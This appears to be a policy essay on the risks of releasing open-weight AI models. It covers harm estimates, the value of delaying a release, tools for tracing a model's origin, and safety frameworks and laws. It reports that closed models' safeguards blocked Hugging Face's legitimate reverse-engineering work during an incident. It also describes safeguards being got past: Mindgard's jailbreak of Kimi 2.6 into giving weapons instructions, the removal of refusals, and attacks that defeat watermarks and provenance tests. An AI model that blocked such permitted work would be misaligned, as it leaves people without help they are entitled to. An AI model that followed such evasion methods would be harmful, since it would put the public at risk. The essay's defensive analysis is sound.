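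*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity instead of giving exact probabilities, and they write down their evidence and assumptions. The bands reflect uncertainty better than exact probabilities would, but the resulting range of expected harm can be very wide. For example, if an event has an annual chance of between 0.1% and 1% and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between one and 100 a year.

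Engineers in those industries have better data than AI assessors. US aviation guidance, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. Airlines know how many hours they fly, but nobody knows how many hours people spend running an open-weight model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable and recommend using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. They also warn that a company that must keep risk below a fixed level has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

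Scenarios are useful for changes whose probability is hard to estimate, such as a well-publicised attack that inspires imitators. An assessor can calculate the harm with and without the change, which shows how much the projection depends on it. Combining the scenarios into a single expected value still requires a probability for each one.

A small change in the share of attacks that defenders stop can have a large effect on how many succeed. Raising that share from 80% to 90% halves the number of successful attacks, as does raising it from 98% to 99%. But attackers adapt, so an assessor can't assume that a defence will keep working as well as it does at launch.

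### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues estimate that publishing the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause $135.8 billion of additional cyber harm a year. The case is hypothetical because Mythos Preview is a closed model.

They start with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many attacks AI would add and how often those attacks would succeed. For credential phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. They estimate that AI would add 16 million attempts, of which 12% would succeed, costing another $19.2 billion.

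The ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion a year for a model that anyone can use through an API. The researchers double this for open weights, because people can modify the model and use it without restriction. The doubled figure ranges from $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion, depending on the estimate used for the cost of cybercrime.

The doubling is the only part of the calculation that distinguishes open weights from an API, and Anterola and colleagues say they based it on their own judgment, without a source. They also say the division of the $500 billion among kinds of attack is illustrative. The calculation helps show how the assumptions fit together, but its result is very weak evidence about the actual cost of a release.

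Applying the higher success rate only to the attempts that AI adds probably makes the estimate too low. If existing phishers also used the model and raised their success rate from 10% to 12%, the additional harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

Leaving out AI's benefits to defenders, by contrast, raises the harm estimates. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from the two least sophisticated groups of attackers, and automated defences work best against the phishing, fraud and common malware these groups use. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from these groups, the estimate for an API would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion, and the estimate for open weights would fall to about $61 billion.

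The choice of baseline matters even more. The researchers calculate that a model that never completed their reference test, a simulated attack on a company network, would still cause about $49.9 billion of harm a year through an API. If people already have open models at that level, the new release adds only the remaining $18 billion, or $36 billion after doubling, which is about a quarter of the headline figure.

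The estimate also covers only one year. In the invented example above, total attacks were 2.7 times the first year's with steady decay and 5.5 times with growth in attacks per user. Someone who used an annual figure as the total harm from a release could underestimate that harm by a similar factor.

### An estimate for pandemics

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a much simpler estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), after Anthropic said it could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Greenblatt guessed that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where no such open models exist and closed ones have good safeguards.

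Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks these models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or a substantial chance of something much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects the worst cases to account for much of the harm, and calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

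At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much, but puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and argues that open weights reduce this risk by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, although this depends on uncertain judgments about the value of the extra research and awareness. Greenblatt therefore recommends campaigning neither for nor against such releases.

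However, Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and operate without human help. The post also argues that developers should filter virology data out of training, which might reduce the risk two- or threefold, and push for better screening of DNA orders.

In a reply, Vasco Grilo compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That share would be 2.36 million people in 2025. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether that was too low or too high, and asked about formal models. Greenblatt knew of some that used expert surveys, but thought they were not yet public.

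The comparison shows that the estimate is not absurdly large, but not that it is right. Greenblatt's figure also covers all open models at this level, not one developer's release. If another developer would have published an equivalent model six months later, a single release would be responsible for about 50,000 expected deaths, even if the danger lasted for decades.

Neither Greenblatt nor Anterola and colleagues cite earlier forecasts, made in the same way, that later events confirmed. Checking the pandemic estimate would take a very long time. If the added risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of no additional pandemic in ten years is 99%, and even at 1% a year it is still 90%. Cyberattacks happen far more often, but the total cost of cybercrime is so uncertain that even $135.8 billion of added harm could be hard to detect.

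### The value of waiting

When a decision is irreversible and its effects are this uncertain, a developer may do better to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for the development of natural areas. A society that clears a forest can't get the original back if it later discovers that the forest was more valuable than farmland. If it waits, it will know more when it decides and can still clear the forest.

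Economists call the gain from waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best decision available now. Waiting can improve the average outcome, so even a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk can gain from it.

Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 100 points, with an 80% chance of 10 points of harm and a 20% chance of 400. The expected harm is 88 points, so publishing now has an expected value of 12, which is better than never publishing.

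Suppose the developer waits six months and learns whether the harm is low or high. Newer models may replace this one in the meantime. If its use halves every 18 months, the delay would reduce the benefits by about a fifth, or 20 points. If the harm turns out to be low, the developer publishes and gains 100 − 20 − 10, or 70 points. If the harm is high, it keeps the weights private and gains nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 70, or 56 points, which is 44 more than publishing immediately.

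The value of waiting depends on how much the developer learns. If six months of testing would reveal only half of the dangerous cases, that value falls to 24 points. If it would reveal fewer than about 31% of them, publishing immediately is better. The OECD says more generally that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. Waiting six months for the result of a planned test is therefore easier to justify than waiting indefinitely in case new evidence appears.

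Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. A developer can learn some things about an AI model without releasing its weights, for example from tests or from another developer's release. But it may learn how people modify and misuse the weights only after publishing them. Offering the model through an API lets the developer see what customers ask for, but not what people would do with a version whose safeguards had been removed.

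Delay can also do permanent damage. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that waiting often reduces total benefits and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. Greenblatt's case for open weights depends partly on such an opportunity, because outside safety research is most useful before much more powerful systems exist. Hospitals that can't send patient data to an API would also lose months of using the model. Risk assessments should weigh these losses against the harm that waiting might prevent.

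Environmental economists have been able to measure quasi-option value in few cases. One study of forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefited the rest of the world. A developer's decision about whether to wait may likewise depend mostly on its basic estimates of benefit and harm. In the example above, if the worst case did 100 points of harm instead of 400, publishing immediately would be worth 72 points and waiting only 56.

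## Monitoring and limiting harm after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no server logs showing how people use them, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Each kind of indirect evidence leaves out something important.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public derivatives | How people modify the model, and how soon | Private versions, and public ones with misleading names |
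| Download counts | Which models attract interest | What people do with a model after downloading it |
| Incident reports | Actual harm, sometimes with details of the method | Harm that nobody reports, and often which model was involved |
| Misuse of similar hosted models | What people attempt | People who avoid hosted models because companies monitor them |

Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" when CBS News checked, up from the 6,000 or more that WXXI News reported in May 2026. People are still uploading these models, but the count doesn't show whether anyone uses the new ones, or whether their users have switched from older ones.

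Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models to infer how people misuse open ones. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could test its own model for the same kinds of misuse. It would be much harder to infer how common that misuse is, because people who fear monitoring have a reason to prefer open weights, as the offenders in IWF's forum reports do, while someone who needs the most capable model may risk using a closed one.

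Incident reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6, which then produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted the developer, Moonshot, but had not heard back. Casper and colleagues write that some major developers of open weights don't consistently offer legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith, which probably means fewer reports.

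Tse and colleagues accept that indirect monitoring does not make up for the loss of direct visibility. Staff at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so it partly reflects a developer's view.

### Finding a model's parent from its weights

Investigators can learn about a release from its derivatives only if they know which models descend from it. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and it does not require or verify information about a model's parents. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models had no such information. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls for a community effort to fill in the missing information, partly by inferring it from the models' weights.

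A fine-tuned model's weights retain traces of the original model. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of internal units in an arbitrary order. Training starts from random weights, so when two models are trained separately, the 17th unit in one has no reason to resemble the 17th unit in the other. Fine-tuning usually keeps the units in the same order as in the original model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this to build a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They paired the units of two models by similarity, then checked whether the paired units appeared in the same order in both models. The order would be random in unrelated models, so they could calculate exactly how likely the observed agreement was to occur by chance.

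Researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that shared Llama 2's architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units and their connections without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that realigns the units before comparing them. It still worked after they retrained entire layers, and it could compare models with different architectures, but unlike the first test, it did not give exact probabilities.

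Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that identifies which model another was derived from. It takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 GB. In their main test, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because the test was small, the actual rate of false matches could still be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence.

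False matches matter because people use these methods to make accusations. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and the group's published analysis disappeared. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

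The tool could help hosts find compressed copies, which a search by hash misses. A 4-bit version of one Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and only 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at 4 bits, the effects of compression and light fine-tuning look alike. So if someone removed a model's refusals with only small changes to the weights, the tool might not be able to tell a compressed copy of that version from a compressed copy of the original.

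Larger changes to a model can also prevent a match. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a method that compares weights directly found almost no similarity after pruning, which removes parts of a model. Comparing how models process the same inputs may work better. *AttnDiff* (2026) does this by comparing patterns of attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of an input. It reports similarities of at least 0.988 after pruning, but that result comes from the method's own developers.

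### Merges and family trees

Investigators can sometimes work out how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. If someone combines 60% of model A with 40% of model B, each merged weight is roughly 0.6a + 0.4b, where a and b are the corresponding weights in A and B. Fitting this equation to many weights at once should reveal the proportions, but A and B usually come from the same base model and are almost identical, so many different proportions fit nearly as well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base model's weights and fit only the changes that fine-tuning made.

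For a merged model with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the estimates were 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The investigator has to supply a list of possible parent models, and the estimates can be misleading if the list omits a real parent.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) also describes reconstructing whole families of models from their weights, in a graph of more than 500 models. Comparing every pair of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons. Comparing each model with a short list of well-known base models would be far more practical. At two minutes per model, reading them all would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. Larger models would take longer, but a big host could probably afford the computing.

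### Finding a model's parent from its outputs

Investigators often can't get the weights of a model behind a commercial application, so they have to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving the same prompts to the suspected parent model and the model that may derive from it, counting how often they produce the same next token, and comparing that count with the agreement between the suspected parent and unrelated control models. If the suspected pair agree on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control agrees with the parent on 500, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. But if the controls have different purposes or languages from the suspected pair, the pair could appear related just because they share a purpose or language.

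A developer can also use its private training records to assess whether another model, or a piece of text, came from its own model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests based on the order in which the developer's model saw its training data. The tests require either a lot of text or training additional models, and outsiders can't run them unless the developer discloses at least part of that order.

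Distillation is a bigger problem for tests that compare weights, because a student trained from scratch shares no weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two as independent. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) addresses this by steering the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on its output picks up a detectable preference. This works only if the teacher's owner controls how it generates text, and someone running a downloaded copy can turn the steering off.

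### Marks embedded in a model

A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights before release so that it can recognise the model's text later. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such watermarks survive common changes to a model. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. For two of the watermarks, the table gives the share of the model's texts that the detector flagged.

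| Change to the model | Mark added by training | Mark added as random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on broad web text | 22% | 29% |

The fine-tuning took 2,500 steps, which many people who modify models could easily run. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that none of the marks they tested is durable enough.

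A weakened watermark can't reliably identify the source of a single text, but it could still help identify which model an application uses, because an investigator can collect hundreds of texts from the application. If the detector flags 22 of 100 texts when it would flag only about five by chance, the probability of getting that many flags by chance is below one in 100 million. This figure assumes that the detector's errors are independent, and they may not be if the texts are all on the same subject.

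Developers can also train watermarks to be more durable. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated a merge at every step while training the watermark. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points after merging with one common method. Fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% for text on the subject of the fine-tuning, as measured by a stricter detector that wrongly flagged 1% of texts.

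None of the developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues reported using any method to trace their models. That makes it harder to study what happens to those models, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Hosts, clouds and payment companies

After a developer loses control of a model, other companies can still make it harder to find, run or sell. Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining points of control, and want them to take over identity checks and monitoring.

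Hosts can remove files and accounts, but Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to find the models that break their rules. Tests of a model's ancestry would help only partly, because descent from Llama is not evidence that a model is harmful. A host would still have to run a suspicious model and test its answers. To save effort, it could start with one model confirmed to break the rules, search for its close relatives, and test only those.

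Payment companies pressured Civitai into the largest documented removal, a ban on models of real people. This pressure works on a business that needs to take payments, but not on hobbyists who share models for free.

Registries such as Ollama could affect many new applications by dropping safety-stripped models, since so many developers use whatever is easy to install.

App stores probably have less influence. They can remove a program that makes sexual images, but its operator can still offer the service through a website, as the commercial applications that Lin and colleagues identified already did.

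Cloud companies have more influence over how people use the largest models than smaller ones. Few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.2, so many users would have to rent one. The cloud company knows who is paying, but if it only rents out the machine, it may not know what the model generates. Monitoring the output would also undermine the confidentiality that leads hospitals and banks to choose open weights. Cloud companies' influence will shrink as smaller models improve, since people can run those at home.

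Governments can also pressure these companies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam describes a US order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order shows that a government can quickly shut down a closed model, but can also cut off many lawful users by doing so. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would leave existing copies running. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

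### Using the time before a capability spreads

Dangerous capabilities often appear first in expensive closed models and become widely available later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She argues that societies should use this time to prepare, and that trying to stop capabilities from spreading is a poor long-term strategy because they keep getting cheaper to reproduce.

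*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides preparations for harmful uses of AI into those that avoid the use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For fraud with a cloned voice, criminal penalties might discourage the attempt, a bank could call the customer back before making a transfer, and compensation would reduce the victim's loss. All of these measures work whichever model the criminal used, including one released years earlier.

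The value of the buffer depends on how quickly people can use it. Suppose someone uses a closed model to find a common software flaw six months before open models can exploit it. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, fewer than 2% will still be exposed when open models catch up. If owners take six months to patch half of the systems, 50% will still be exposed.

Software is well suited to this kind of defence because a company can send the same repair to millions of machines. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into attacks. For flaws like these, defenders have the time between publication and installation, which may be much shorter than the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. Hospitals with old equipment they can't easily update may benefit little from either period.

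Biological defences take longer to build, but a single defence can block many different attacks. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Tse and colleagues give mandatory screening as an example of making society more resilient. The requirement has to cover nearly all suppliers, because if only 90% screen orders, a determined buyer can look for one of the other 10%. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would also need controls.

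Some harms are much harder to adapt to. A woman has no equivalent of a software patch to stop strangers from making sexual images of her. Faster removal and better legal remedies can limit the damage, but only after the images exist. Assessors should therefore count less on future defences when assessing a model that makes such images than when assessing one that finds repairable software flaws.

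A developer can give defenders time to prepare by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights last. Defenders could therefore use the model to find flaws before everyone had it. If a developer immediately publishes the weights of a model more capable than any closed model, defenders don't get that time.

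Open weights can also help defenders respond, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in. According to CBS News, the company turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer software.

This case is good evidence that defenders can need models that their suppliers can't restrict during an emergency. It is only one case, though, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Companies with closed models could solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. The case also doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, since attackers benefit from the same lack of restrictions. Tse and colleagues say the overall effect depends on whether defences improve faster than open models' capabilities and attackers' access to them.

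### Using the findings in the next decision

Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer suspends a release if the risk is unacceptable. If the developer learns of such a risk only after publishing the weights, it can no longer suspend that model's release, and other companies and institutions have to limit the harm. The discovery can still change what the developer does with its next model.

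Monitoring can improve the estimates in a projection of future harm. Developers can use surveys and application counts to help estimate the number of users, abuse of hosted models to help decide which misuses to include, and incident reports to help estimate how severe those misuses are and how often defences stop them. Developers should also check their earlier predictions. If they expected people to take six months to remove a model's refusals and it took a day, they should expect the next model's refusals to be removed just as quickly.

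A developer could measure capability gains in a similar way. A year after release, it could repeat its original worst-case tests using the best public derivatives and tools. Suppose the most dangerous version it made before release scored 40%, and the best version a year later scores 55%. The original tests missed at least 15 percentage points of improvement, either because it came after release or because the developer overlooked it, so the next release needs a larger safety margin. Private versions may have improved even more.

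Test results from an earlier model can't replace tests of a new one. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they significantly change the training data, training methods, architecture or use of tools. They also want regular reviews of whether the threshold for release should change as capabilities accumulate.

Evidence of a model's harms may arrive too late to inform decisions about releasing the next few models. Some misuse of Stable Diffusion was still growing two years after its release. A developer that published a model every eight weeks, roughly the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, would release 13 more before it had two years of evidence about the first.

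## What developers' frameworks and laws require

A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. To judge how well a framework or law deals with open weights, it helps to ask whether the developer has to test modified versions, how long a period the assessment covers, what the developer must do after release, and what happens if the risk later proves unacceptable.

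The table gives the answers for four frameworks and four sets of public rules. Tse and colleagues at Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote one of the frameworks specifically for open weights. The others are Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The public rules are the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and guidance from TC260, a Chinese national standards committee.

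| Document | Tests of modified versions | Period covered | Duties after release | If the risk later proves unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Yes, including fine-tuning and merging | None stated | Indirect monitoring | Hosts and others have to respond |
| Meta | Yes, with training in dangerous fields | None stated for a model | Update the risk report after major changes or incidents | No procedure for published weights |
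| OpenAI | Yes, fine-tuning before an open release | None stated | None specific to published weights | No procedure for published weights |
| Google | Not specified for open releases | Until the next evaluation | Update the safety case as needed | No procedure for published weights |
| EU Act and code | Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks | Whole lifecycle, with no number of years | Monitoring, incident reports, updated risk reports | Commission can request withdrawal or recall |
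| SB 53 | Developer decides | None stated | Incident reports, usually within 15 days | No power of recall |
| RAISE Act | Developer decides | None stated | Incident reports within 72 hours | No power of recall |
| TC260's advice on open models | Not specified | None stated | Tell users about risks and prohibited uses | Not specified |

None of these documents requires anyone to project a released model's harm over a stated number of years. They differ much more in what a developer must test and who can act after release.

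### Four dimensions and three zones

Developers who use the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework judge a release on four dimensions.

- Deployment environment is where and how people will use the model, including whether anyone can supervise them.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, from a casual user with a published jailbreak to a group with resources like the developer's own.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do for an attacker, including after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
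- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The risk becomes unacceptable when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions together instead of testing each one separately. A model that finds software flaws might therefore be acceptable where hospitals install fixes within a week and unacceptable where they take six months. But people in both places can download published weights, so the developer can't limit the model to the better-prepared one.

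The judgement also depends on how resilient society is at the time of release. It can become too strict if defences improve, or too lenient if people learn to get more out of the model. The framework has no scale for any of the dimensions, and Tse and colleagues expect different people to reach different conclusions about the same model.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights if the remaining risk is acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. This condition is hard to meet because refusals that users can remove barely reduce that risk.

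Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. Identity checks, filters and monitoring can keep a closed model's risk tolerable but stop working once the weights are public, so the framework recommends limiting access instead. The developer might offer an API, admit vetted researchers or approve individual downloads while it decides whether to publish fully. Tse and colleagues set no minimum time for this limited access.

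The developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. If it discovers only after publication that a model belongs in that zone, the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses", because nobody can reverse the release. For example, hosts could remove copies, and suppliers could screen DNA orders more carefully. This is realistic, but the framework does not assign any organisation to coordinate or pay for the response. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for modified models as an open question.

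Tse and colleagues would base the depth of a developer's testing partly on how its open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests. This keeps costs down for small projects. But because closed models keep improving, an open model could qualify for simplified tests despite having abilities that would have required an outside audit a year or two earlier.

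### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai also provided the framework's main example of a staged release. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Axios reported that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, who has co-written reports for Concordia AI, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

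The weights came out close to the promised date. An article by the Italian company Noze, *GLM-5.3*, dates them to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives benchmark scores and describes how the company ran the hacking tests. It contains no results from the safety evaluation, and it doesn't identify the partners or state whether anyone tested a maliciously fine-tuned version.

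Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would give only verified users access to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions of its model *GLM-5.3*, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai can enforce that limit on its own servers, but Hugging Face's record for the model showed no restriction on downloads on 8 September, when the download count was 442,064. The model card lists the same hacking scores that Z.ai announced in August, so there is no sign that the company removed these abilities before publication. It may have strengthened the model's refusals, but users can remove them. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the published model.

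Z.ai released one model before the evaluation ended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence while the larger model's weights were still pending. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times, according to Noze.

The larger model's licence is almost as permissive, but a company whose group has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The requirement applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have the means to monitor customers, but not to someone running a copy at home.

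Two weeks is enough time to run existing tests and fix some faults, but it gives defenders only a small head start. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, nearly three-quarters will still be exposed after two weeks.

A two-week trial is very weak evidence about harm over several years. If serious incidents happen at random and none occurs during the trial, the true rate could still be as high as three every two weeks, or 78 a year, at 95% confidence. Vetted partners' behavior is also a poor guide to how often attackers will misuse a model.

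Some dangers arise only after the trial ends. If people discover a major new way to misuse a model once a year on average, the chance of such a discovery is about 4% in a given two weeks and 95% over three years. Two weeks of tests on GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured the effect of the further training that more than doubled its score on one exploitation test by August. A short evaluation can support a judgement about later years only if the developer adds a safety margin for such gains, and Z.ai's model card doesn't give one.

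OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two companies can keep that restriction for as long as the danger lasts, whereas Z.ai gave up control over access when it published its model weights.

### Meta's framework and Muse Spark

Meta rates the risk from a model before safeguards as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Until April 2026, its policy was not to release a model rated high and to stop developing one rated critical. Meta can now proceed in both cases if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The new policy is stricter in one respect, because a model now counts as high-risk if it "substantially contributes" to a catastrophic attack, even if the attack would be possible without it.

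Meta assumes that adversaries can further train a model it releases openly. Before release, it therefore trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most that an adversary could achieve. Meta also gives this test version tools from the "current ecosystem", so the estimate doesn't cover tools developed later.

The first cybersecurity test is also limited because it counts only ten attempts at each challenge, which suits a monitored service better than a downloaded model. If a model's chance of solving simple hacking challenges within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower without harder tests. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at each challenge has a 40% chance of solving one within ten attempts, well below the threshold. Someone running it at home could make 100 attempts and have a 99% chance. Real challenges vary more than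 this example assumes, and some may be impossible for the model however often it tries.

Meta also restricts the framework to catastrophes whose effects are immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy. It leaves harms that build up gradually to other internal processes. This keeps the framework manageable, but persistence often matters because harm accumulates.

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta judged that Muse Spark, a closed model that runs its AI assistant, probably reached "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta lowered the rating to moderate by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent malicious use and monitoring potential attackers over time. The detection and monitoring depend on Meta's servers, so an open release would lose them. The complete system refused 98% of requests on one biological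 test, but someone with the weights could also remove the model's trained refusals.

On Meta's test of the hardest steps in creating a biological threat, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and an unnamed open model scored 56.3, so Meta could argue that releasing Muse Spark's weights would add little biological risk. But Muse Spark scored higher than the same model on the chemical version, 66.7 to 53.3. Meta's current criteria compare catastrophic outcomes with what people could achieve without general-purpose AI, so the existence of an equally dangerous model would not by itself justify a lower rating.

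Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and has promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's framework covers a model if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models. It also covers models at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. A small open model could meet none of these criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 would be harder to exclude because of the original Muse Spark's rating.

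When Meta releases the weights of a closed model, it has to update that model's risk report. For a model like Muse Spark, the update would have to explain what replaces the monitoring. The strongest evidence would show that the model stays below "high" in biology and chemistry after Meta removes its refusals and trains it for misuse.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 framework matches its tests to the access that attackers will have, so if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, it tests fine-tuned versions, as it did for gpt-oss. A model rated "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. For closed models, these can include monitoring and restricting accounts, but OpenAI couldn't use either for gpt-oss if better tools later raised the model to "High".

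Google's framework explicitly allows for progress between tests by setting an alert level below each dangerous level of capability, so that a warning comes before a model can reach the dangerous level between evaluations. Suppose a model's score rises by two points a month as people find better ways to use it. If Google repeats the tests every three months, the alert level needs to be six points below the dangerous level. A later test can't restore control over published weights, so a margin meant to last three years would have to be 72 points.

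Google also protects the weights of its most capable models against theft, partly because anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. Anyone could also remove the safeguards from weights that Google publishes, such as those of its Gemma models, so publishing a model at one of the dangerous levels would defeat the purpose of protecting such weights. The framework would be clearer if Google said how far below those levels an open model has to be.

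### The EU's power to request a recall

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Open models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. According to the Act's introductory text, systemic risk can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and depends partly on how the developer releases the model and whether people can remove its guardrails.

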